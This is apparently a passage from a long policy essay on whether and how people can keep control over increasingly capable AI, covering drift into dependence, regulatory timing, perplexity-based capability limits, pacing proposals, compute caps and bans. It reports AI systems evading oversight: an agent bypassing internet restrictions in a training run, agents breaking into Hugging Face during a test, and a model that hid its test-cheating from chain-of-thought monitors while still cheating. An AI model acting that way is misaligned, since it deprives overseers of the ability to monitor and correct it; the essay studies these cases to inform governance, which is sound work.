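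A cyborg period ends when people stop improving the result. People can still keep control after that by keeping a veto, even if it makes the results worse. In the hotel experiment, giving people the final say lowered accuracy by four percentage points. A hospital or a court might gladly accept that loss to keep a person responsible for the decision, but a trading firm under pressure from its rivals might not.

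The length of the period also affects which kind of integration could matter. Neuralink took ten years to get from its founding to permission for a pivotal trial, and that trial is for people with a devastating illness. Before agreeing to brain surgery, healthy people would want much better evidence of safety and a device that works much better than a keyboard. Some people might have useful implants before the period ends if it lasts as long as it did in chess, but if it lasts only a few years, nearly everyone will have nothing closer than an assistant on a screen.

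## Whether the decision must be made before AI surpasses humans

Premise 4 is that people must secure control before AI surpasses them, because afterwards they will be unable to. Critics reply that people now know too little to decide well. Meanwhile, companies and governments are giving AI systems more and more of their work, so they may settle much of the question of integration by habit, before anyone considers it.

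### Deliberate decisions and drift

A decision about AI is deliberate when people know roughly what the options are, someone with the authority to choose picks one, and they can reverse the choice if it turns out badly. Ordinary usage doesn't require the last condition, since people deliberately have children and can't undo it. It matters here because the options are so poorly understood that anyone choosing among them should expect to make mistakes.

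Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system that decides which emergency patients to treat first. The board compares it with the nurses' judgement for six months, votes to adopt it, and keeps enough nurses in practice to take over again. At another hospital, nurses start checking their decisions with an AI assistant because it saves time. The queue moves faster, so managers stop replacing nurses who leave. Five years later nobody there could run the emergency room without the assistant, although the board never voted on it. Patients might notice no difference between the hospitals on an ordinary day, but only the first could cope if its system started making mistakes.

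The second hospital has drifted. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Eric Schmidt wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, describes a loss of control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Drift doesn't always end badly. Nobody voted to adopt the telephone, and few people regret it. But when a society drifts, nobody is responsible for noticing that going back is getting harder.

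Authority is the hardest of the three conditions to meet. A parliament can license brain implants, a hospital board can reject a system, and a person can cancel a subscription, but none of them can decide whether AI will surpass humans. "Humans must decide" therefore refers to thousands of separate decisions by people who each control a small part of the outcome.

### The case for deciding early

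The argument for urgency begins with the claim that once a party has fallen behind, it can't impose terms. In June 1215, English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta while he was weak. About ten weeks later the Pope annulled it at John's request, and the two sides were soon at war. The barons secured their terms in time, but they still had to be strong enough to enforce them.

This is a problem for premise 4, because a law won't restrain a superintelligence merely because it was passed before AI surpassed humans. The decision has to have a lasting effect. People could decide not to build such a system, to build it without the means to resist them, or to shape its goals while developers can still retrain it. Each of these has to happen beforehand, so premise 4 holds for them, but the premise doesn't show that any of them would work.

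Long before AI surpasses people in general, dependence on it can make it hard to stop using. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, yet struggle to do so because it has no workable alternative. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, dependence also reinforces itself. Once AI systems set the pace of an operation, people need more AI just to keep up, and eventually they can't remove it from essential services without risking collapse. Removing AI from the armed forces would be especially difficult, since it could leave a country unable to defend itself.

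Governments are also slow. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, by Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, calls this the pacing problem. The EU's AI Act entered into force 40 months after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, a law proposed today that took as long would enter into force after ten doublings, when AI could complete tasks about a thousand times as long as it can now. Legislatures can act much faster in an emergency, as many did at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, but they usually wait until the emergency has begun.

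Meanwhile, competitors may go ahead, as Vinge warned. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* cites the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949. The article also cites CRISPR, a method of editing genes, as proof that ethical consensus "means little when one actor decides to move fast and alone". In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create gene-edited babies, although most of his colleagues thought nobody should do so yet.

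A Chinese court later sent He Jiankui to prison, and no wave of imitators followed. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but after a treaty against their spread and decades of diplomacy, only nine have them today. Late rules can still work if the parties they bind are roughly as capable as those enforcing them, but Premise 4 is about an AI that might be far more capable.

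Governments also have reasons to hold back. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that most states worry more about regulating AI too much than too little, and that this is rational for small countries, which have to follow rules made elsewhere. But if every government waits for another to act first, AI companies make the decision.

### Whether there is a point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, defined the point of no return as the day when people trying to reduce the risks of AI lose the ability to reduce them much. He described three ways this could happen before any machine had taken over:

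- A company is about to deploy a superhuman AI that nobody knows how to align, and others will soon be able to copy it.
- Less general AI systems have spread through the economy, and the people who profit from them can block any change of course.
- AI-driven persuasion has split the public into hostile camps that can no longer discuss the danger seriously.

Anyone who plans to act shortly before a takeover might therefore act years too late.

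People can lose influence over the future gradually, starting long before anyone worries about it, though the phrase suggests a single day. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes a quick, open takeover from weaknesses that accumulate until some trigger point. Steadily rising costs can produce such a point without any dramatic event.

Suppose a city uses AI to run its water supply. Going back to human operators would cost $2 million today, and the cost rises by half every year as experienced staff retire and the city replaces its old controls. If the council could afford at most $10 million, it would lose the option after four years, and probably nobody would notice. If the city kept some operators in practice and rehearsed a changeover every year, the cost might rise by only 10% a year, and the city would keep the option for almost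 seventeen years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* recommends precautions of this kind and concludes that such losses of control aren't inevitable.

The council's limit isn't fixed either. If the system started poisoning people, the city would find more than $10 million. Countries have rebuilt themselves after wars that destroyed most of their industry, so people can probably recover from almost any dependence if they are desperate enough and nobody stops them. Most forms of reliance on AI therefore get harder to reverse over time but never become impossible to reverse. A few events would be irreversible however much people spent, such as human extinction, the publication of a dangerous model that thousands of people then copy, or the rise of a more capable party that resists being removed.

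### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control" that makes early decisions look much less attractive. When a technology is new, nobody can predict its effects on society. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is hard. Waiting therefore improves one condition for a deliberate decision, knowledge of the options, but worsens another, the chance to reverse the decision.

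Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it changes quickly, spreads across many industries and is hard to see into. But *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that the United States and other industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks remarkably well since Collingridge described the dilemma. For example, governments made cars cleaner after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. The article adds that regulating late counts as success only if the damage in the meantime isn't sudden or irreversible. Supporters of premise 4 think a loss of control to AI would be irreversible, so the car example doesn't reassure them.

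Regulators also knew the chemistry of exhaust gases even as car engines changed, an advantage they lack with AI. According to the article, societies have more trouble with risks that have new causes, that depend heavily on how people respond, or that come from broad and poorly defined capabilities. AI has all of these features. The article also describes research on fisheries, where political pressure leads officials to interpret uncertainty optimistically and allow too much fishing. AI companies and their investors have similar reasons to favour optimistic interpretations, so waiting for more evidence may still lead to a biased decision.

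*Artificial Canaries* proposes watching for early warning signs, so that governments can focus on uses of AI that are close enough to understand but not yet widespread. Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* recommends experiments in which regulators, companies and the public learn together from an early stage. Both approaches would help with gradual changes, but a warning sign is less useful if the next stage arrives before anyone can respond, which might happen if AI began to speed up its own development.

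### "AI as Normal Technology"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that there will be time to respond. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects, but over several decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing better AI methods, turning those methods into products, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work and law around them. Each stage has its own delays, and a breakthrough in methods does little to shorten the delays in the other three.

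Electricity illustrates the last stage. Nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, electric motors had hardly shown up in productivity figures, because factories gained little from them until owners redesigned the buildings and retrained the workers. Safety also slows adoption. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases, partly because one of the clues it relied on was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of total working hours. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the percentages matter less than the gap between trying a tool and relying on it.

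In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this long chain gives people "many points of leverage". Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, so society can intervene at that stage even if the technology advances very quickly. For instance, after a sudden stock market crash in 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new automatic trading halts. Narayanan and Kapoor still call for action now through "no regret" policies that would help whatever happens, such as protecting whistleblowers, giving governments more technical expertise and making companies report failures.

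Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, which forecasts rapid AI progress, accepts that widespread adoption is hard. In *My AI Opinions*, he estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 90% of office-type jobs to actually doing half of such work. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. He points out that AI, unlike electricity, might become very good at arranging its own adoption. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens suspects that the essay it responds to is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and thinks AI governance is too urgent to wait.

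Slow diffusion protects people only from harms that depend on wide use. OpenAI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, before any customer was involved. An AI system wouldn't need to spend forty years spreading through ordinary factories before it could help one company or army far outstrip its rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although competition may be most intense there. They also acknowledge that regulators were slow to deal with social media, where it is hard to prove what caused a given harm. Their argument is strong for hospitals, courts and most offices, where people are most likely to drift into dependence on AI, so it shows that there is still time to prevent much of that dependence. It is weaker for the laboratories where a superintelligence would first appear.

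### Failed dates, premature rules and alarm

For seventy years, people have predicted human-level AI too early. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop hoped that ten men could make significant progress in two months. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. Reorganising society around those dates would have wasted a lot of effort.

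This record is a good reason to distrust any particular date, including Schmidt and Mundie's five years. But it doesn't show that the event is far off now, and experts have recently underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe Kokotajlo's 2021 forecasts of the technology as "eerily accurate". His forecasts of its social effects were mostly wrong, as he has conceded. This is a problem for supporters of an early decision, who need to know the social effects to choose well.

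Early rules may also address the wrong risks. The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, during the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add rules for models that people could use for almost anything. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that labels such as "high-risk" can cover a whole industry, so software that only reads scanned insurance forms faces the same burdens as software that decides claims.

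Nuclear power shows how much harm misjudging a risk can do. Narayanan and Kapoor think a backlash over safety severely limited its use in many countries. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites an estimate that air pollution from American coal power stations killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Experts project a total of about 4,000 cancer deaths from Chernobyl, the worst reactor accident so far. A country that burned coal because it feared reactors probably made itself less safe. But the article also attributes reactors' good safety record to backup systems, training and close monitoring, so early caution did a lot of good where it led to better engineering. The lesson for AI is to make early rules easy to revise, as the EU did with its draft.

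Alarm can also help people who want power or money. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a supposed "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, American satellites had shown that the United States was well ahead, but it still built a thousand new missiles. Someone who believes that the first superintelligence will decide everything has a similar reason to race for it, or to demand that one trusted organisation control all powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such restrictions reduce competition and create single points of failure, and so could increase the risks they are meant to prevent.

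A danger can be real even if some people exploit it, and delay also benefits somebody, usually whoever is already ahead. Still, the objection helps voters judge a proposal made in the name of urgency. They can ask whether the proposal gives its authors new powers, when those powers expire and who can take them away. Urgency can't justify giving a government emergency powers over AI with no end date.

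### How much a year's wait is worth

The two sides disagree about whether what people would learn by waiting is worth the risk. Suppose that deciding now would protect something worth 100, and that waiting a year carries a 5% chance of losing it. The expected loss from waiting is then 5, so waiting is better only if what people learn during the year is worth more than 5.

Suppose people have to choose between two policies, and the wrong choice would cause a loss of 20. At present they know so little that they have a 50% chance of choosing wrong. If a year of research would lower that chance to 30%, it would reduce their expected loss by 20% of 20, or 4, and they should decide now. If it would lower the chance to 10%, it would reduce their expected loss by 8, and they should wait.

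The answer therefore depends on a guess about the danger and a guess about the research. Someone who puts the chance of loss at 0.5% should wait in both cases, but at 20% they should wait in neither. Narayanan and Kapoor note that published estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude, and they argue against basing policy on them because there are no similar past events to count and no reliable model to calculate from. They have a point, but people who wait are also guessing that the danger is small compared with what they will learn.

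The comparison also depends on how much deciding now would reduce the danger and how long the wait would last. If deciding now would only halve the danger, the expected loss from waiting a year would be 2.5 instead of 5. But a one-year wait can easily turn into ten. At 5% a year, the chance of loss over ten years is about 40%, and people will probably learn less from each additional year of research than from the one before.

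People can also take a reversible step. Suppose it costs 1 and lowers the chance of loss during the year from 5% to 1%. The total expected cost is then 2, and people still learn as much as they would by waiting. The table shows each choice's net result compared with deciding permanently now.

| Choice | Learning worth 0 | Learning worth 4 | Learning worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide permanently now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
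| Wait a year | −5 | −1 | +3 |
| Take a reversible step | −2 | +2 | +6 |

With these numbers, the reversible step is always better than waiting, and it is better than a permanent decision whenever the learning is worth more than 2. Collingridge similarly recommended technologies and policies that are easy to correct, because he thought people would never predict the effects of technology well enough. For AI, this could mean licences that expire, or trial periods for automated services with staff who can take over. For integration with machines, it would favour devices that people can take off over those that need surgery.

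However, the step has to be reversible in practice, and temporary measures often last. The British Parliament brought back income tax in 1842 for three years, and the tax still exists, though Parliament must choose each year to renew it. With AI, the larger worry is that people may be able to reverse a step only while they are still more capable than AI. Reversible steps therefore let people postpone the final decision about AI, but not the decision to keep that choice open.

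### Whether the outcome is inevitable

If AI were certain to surpass humans and take control whatever anyone did, there would be nothing to decide. Sutton comes close to this view when he argues that succession is inevitable because nobody can act for all of humanity. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) rejects it in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, writing that superintelligence "isn't something that happens to us; we control it", and that timelines are "something we are collectively deciding".

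Both views are partly right. A single company that stopped building AI would probably change the date of superintelligence very little, so the outcome looks inevitable to its staff. But all the companies and governments together could change that date a great deal. Nielsen's "we" includes everyone who would have to cooperate, and whether they can is an open question.

Feasible technologies don't always get built. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a human. The comparison with AI is limited, because few people wanted to clone humans and most countries with the expertise forbid it, whereas AI is enormously profitable. Nielsen also observes that thousands of people organised their lives around artificial general intelligence while it was still imaginary, and that their shared vision is a large part of why it is being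 built. Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can therefore help make it so, by convincing people who might have objected that objecting is pointless.

People may also be able to choose what kind of AI arrives. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that how closely humans guide self-improving AI will be "more of a choice rather than an inevitability". He bases this on systems built from separate parts that engineers could understand and change, a structure he thinks today's neural networks lack. His claim holds only if developers adopt this design, which is still at an early stage, before systems they can't understand become too useful to give up.

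In a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that any single measure could make technology safe and put his hopes in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". *Superintelligence Strategy* warns, however, that small decisions can each look sensible and together give control away. Small decisions can keep people in control only if someone regularly checks their combined effect and has the power to change course.

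## How fast to build AI and how fast to integrate with it

If the more capable party ends up in control, people's chances of keeping it depend on how fast both AI and people improve. The main proposals differ in how they would affect the capability gap between them.

Suppose AI and people start with equal ability, AI's ability doubles every year, and people's grows by 2% a year through better teaching, drugs or implants. The table shows where AI would stand after ten years if one thing changed.

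| Policy | AI's ability after ten years (people = 1) |
|---|---|
| No change | 840 |
| People improve by 4% a year | 692 |
| People improve by 10% a year | 395 |
| AI doubles every two years | 26 |
| The law caps AI at twice human ability | 2 |
| AI development stops | 0.8 |

The numbers in this example are invented, and ability has no agreed scale. But as long as AI improves much faster than people, slowing AI narrows the gap far more than helping people improve faster. In this example, making people improve five times as fast cuts AI's lead by only about half, while halving AI's pace cuts it by a factor of 32.

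### Limits relative to people

*People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November 2026, ties the speed of building AI to the speed of integrating with it. In this statement, OpenAI proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as developers become more confident in their safety methods and "as human capabilities grow". Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit, Altman added that society will soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming".

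Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested a weaker measure, a limit on how much AI capability could grow each year, along with an international inspectorate. A yearly limit slows AI but lets its lead over people grow forever, while the new proposal limits the lead itself. The 2023 paper also warned that stopping superintelligence altogether would take something like a global surveillance regime, and might fail even then. Limiting AI's lead would need much of the same inspection, because a developer that secretly exceeded the limit would gain a great deal.

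The phrase "as human capabilities grow" needs a tighter definition. A programmer can do much more with an AI assistant than without one. If that counts as growth in human capability, every improvement in AI raises the cap on the next one, so the cap never constrains AI development. To avoid this, regulators would have to measure people's capabilities without the AI in question, or count only tools that people could still check and manage without.

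The clause would also give AI companies a commercial reason to hurry human enhancement, since they would be allowed to build more capable AI as people became more capable. OpenAI already has a stake in Merge Labs, the brain-interface company that Altman co-founded. That is a good reason to have someone other than AI companies decide when human capabilities have grown enough, though it doesn't show a hidden motive.

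### What perplexity measures

OpenAI proposes using perplexity, alongside other tests, as the measure for a limit, and calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), had made the case for perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November.

Developers begin by training a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining. Afterwards they can test the model on text it hasn't seen. If p₁ is the probability that it gave to the first token that actually came next, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on for N tokens, then

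log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Its perplexity would be e^0.69, or about 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI's main test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that it kept out of training.

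The scores below come from Pachocki's essay, and the last two columns follow from the formula if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open maths problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Window where Pachocki expects more surprises | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

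Pachocki argues that pretraining produces most of a model's intelligence, and that later techniques mainly draw it out. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he says it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year when one that scored about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results. He thinks the same could happen in AI research, with an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". AI will probably help with monitoring and alignment too, but he doubts it will help fast enough. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, and on what they must achieve before going past it.

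Pachocki himself lists some of the measure's weaknesses, and Mint's *Explained* reproduces his list. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also doesn't measure what developers add after pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Text is never fully predictable, so the score has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Near the floor, small improvements in the score would accompany large gains in intelligence, so the last stretch before a limit could be the most dangerous even though the score would barely change.

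The second weakness is the most serious for a limit. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because most of the progress in that period came after pretraining. METR's time horizon rose about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have prevented hardly any of that rise. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful and notes that scores have been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph may be an artefact of the measurement.

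Comparing companies is a smaller problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a word takes two tokens instead of one, the same uncertainty is spread over both, which halves the score per token. Anthropic would then seem closer to any fixed limit than it was. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring uncertainty per byte of text, which doesn't depend on how a model splits words. Microsoft has also run one of its own models, which uses OpenAI's tokens, on OpenAI's test text and reported a score of 0.819.

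In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that a developer could easily make a model's perplexity score worse without losing much of the ability it wanted. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer could do it on purpose. A company that wanted to stay under a limit would have a reason to, so inspectors would need access to the training run as well as the score.

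None of this shows how capable a model is "relative to people". In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that people did worse on the same test than even the small language models of the time. By this measure AI overtook people years ago, when it could do little useful work. Perplexity can rank models, but no score means "as capable as a person". OpenAI would need its "other evaluations" to compare models with people, and it hasn't said what they are. Developers could match each score to what models at that level can do, but only after building them, since the abilities have been a surprise each time.

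### The monitoring test

For the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to focus on whether they can monitor a model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, which a second model can also check for signs of cheating or deceit.

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever it wrote about cheating on programming tasks. The model learned to stop mentioning the cheating but often continued to cheat. Pachocki expects this kind of monitoring to degrade further and models to notice more often when they are being tested. He says developers might, for example, have to find a successor to chain-of-thought monitors before going past the limit.

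A pass mark would be hard to set. Suppose testers plant 100 sabotage attempts in a model's work and the monitor catches 98. If the model does a million tasks a day and attempts sabotage in one of every 100,000, the monitor will miss about one real attempt every five days. Whether that is tolerable depends on the worst thing the model could do in one attempt. The planted attempts may also be easier to spot than real ones, particularly if the model can tell the difference.

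According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. A monitoring test covers only one part of control, because a developer that can see what a model is doing must still be able to stop it, and be willing to do so when a rival is close behind.

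### Slowing everyone down

Amodei would limit how fast AI advances rather than how far. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also asked democratic governments and the industry to manage the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export restrictions. Employees of AI companies made a similar appeal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

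On the same day as OpenAI's statement, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks before training a model, using it internally or selling it, to submit to testing and audits, and to accept the embedded evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the other two elements. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, and meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

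If each model had to wait 90 days before it could help build its successor, the feedback loop in which AI improves AI could go through at most about four generations a year, or about six with a 60-day wait. The waiting period would restrict companies most in an intelligence explosion, when a generation might otherwise take weeks. But it would not limit how much each generation can improve, and the previous model could continue the research in the meantime. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

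Amodei rejects a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. He objects to treating the risk as fixed, because it depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. This is a fair point about the average developer, but it is less reassuring in a race, where the least careful serious competitor may determine the outcome.

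His answer is a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and the others copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the safety gains don't justify this if even the best safety practices are far from good enough.

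Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make a different objection. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might do, so a system that judges models one at a time could officially approve dangerous ones. This objection also applies to OpenAI's thresholds, but not to a simple waiting period, which slows every model without anyone having to judge it.

### What companies paused and how governments responded

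OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run had bypassed restrictions on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

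Anthropic's measures are smaller. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company delayed the pretraining of its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety work, and more than 100 others are to follow. Anthropic also plans to try its own waiting period of 14 days, which would still allow 26 generations a year.

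These pauses are short given the pace of progress they are meant to slow. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, six weeks is about a third of the doubling time. The pauses show that a company can stop for a while and survive, which counts against the claim that competition makes any restraint impossible. But both companies chose when to stop and when to start again, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

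Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He notes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says that getting as much of his own framework passed as possible will be a top priority for him.

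The US government has imposed few binding rules on AI. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends steps similar to some that Amodei proposes, but it is voluntary. Amodei argues that a single company backing out could endanger the public. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow the country and let China catch up. His administration did set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

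Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Common Dreams reports that Sanders compared AI development to a car speeding towards a cliff and said the driver has to brake. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of both houses in January, although the White House may resist.

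Amodei proposes tighter export controls to address the worry about China. If China can't buy advanced chips, he argues, American companies can be more careful. The controls would give them some room to do so, but may also hinder the international coordination he wants. Chinese leaders may see little reason to join an agreement on pace with a country that is trying to keep them behind, especially if the agreement would make that country's lead permanent.

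### Capping computing power

Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train AI, which would limit how capable a model can become, and on the computing power used to operate it, which would limit how fast it can run. The cap on operation would also help his slow chief executive, who could keep up with a company that ran only slightly faster than she did. He thinks the caps are enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, which could contain security features like those in phones.

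Computing power is much easier to define than intelligence, but the same amount of it does more each year as algorithms improve. Published estimates of that improvement range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. After three years under a fixed cap, developers could do what would once have taken between 3.4 and 1,000 times as much computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research on algorithms as well. Stein-Perlman, who also prefers compute caps, objects that if only the models that companies train were limited, methods would keep improving and AI would advance suddenly when the limit ended.

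Aguirre would use the time to build what he calls tool AI. These systems could be far better than people in one field, such as drug design, as long as they didn't combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. People would fall behind in many separate skills but not in the combination that he thinks decides who is in control. He is open to building something more independent later, once humanity as a whole has deliberately chosen it. Developers would have to resist pressure to build agents sooner, though, because customers with several good tools will want an agent to operate them.

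### Halting AI while people catch up

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a strictly enforced international ban on AI development. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, leaving nobody to make a second attempt. As a safe threshold, they suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban publishing research that makes AI more efficient, because such research would let people do more with the chips a fixed cap allows.

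A ban can't easily last forever, so they also discuss ways out of it, and they think making people smarter is a promising one. They want researchers clever enough to work out how to align a superintelligence and to recognise when their own plan isn't good enough, though they don't expect enhanced people to keep pace with one. This goal is much easier than Kurzweil's or Musk's because it would require a few exceptional scientists instead of a whole population with implants, and they would need to be good enough only once, before anyone switched the machine on.

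One objection to enhancing human intelligence is that it would take decades. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation can already choose among embryos by genetic score, but Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would raise IQ by only about 2.5 points on average with the predictors then available. Better predictors would help, and editing many genes at once might do much more, though nobody has shown that it is safe. Even then, a child conceived in 2027 would be about 25 in 2053. Treatments for adults would work sooner if they existed, but no brain implant yet makes healthy people more intelligent.

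The ban would therefore have to hold for perhaps thirty years, through changes of government in every major country, while each of them could gain a great deal by cheating. Supporters can reply that nuclear weapons treaties have lasted longer, and that slow progress is better than extinction if those are the alternatives. This reply works only for people who share their estimate of the danger. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% may think that avoiding it doesn't justify thirty years without AI's help in medicine.

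Enhancement also has a version of the control problem. Parents who chose their children's genes for intelligence couldn't choose what those children would want, and a small group of people much cleverer than everyone else would have unusual power. But they would still be human, with friends, one lifetime each and no way to copy themselves. The rest of humanity would therefore have far more time to respond to them than to a machine.

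### The lives that delay costs

If AI would save lives, slowing it down means some people will die before it can save them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He argues that everyone now alive will die without it, so a cautious patient wouldn't simply refuse the operation.

In his simplest case, people now alive have 40 more years on average. A successful superintelligence would provide medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it offers 1,400 × (1 − p) years and never launching it offers 40. Launching is better whenever

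p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

That case leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make the launch safer. Suppose p falls by a fixed percentage each year and people die at an even rate of one in 40 a year. The best time to launch is when another year of safety research would save fewer expected years of life than people would lose by dying too early to benefit.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is at or below | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% |
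|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
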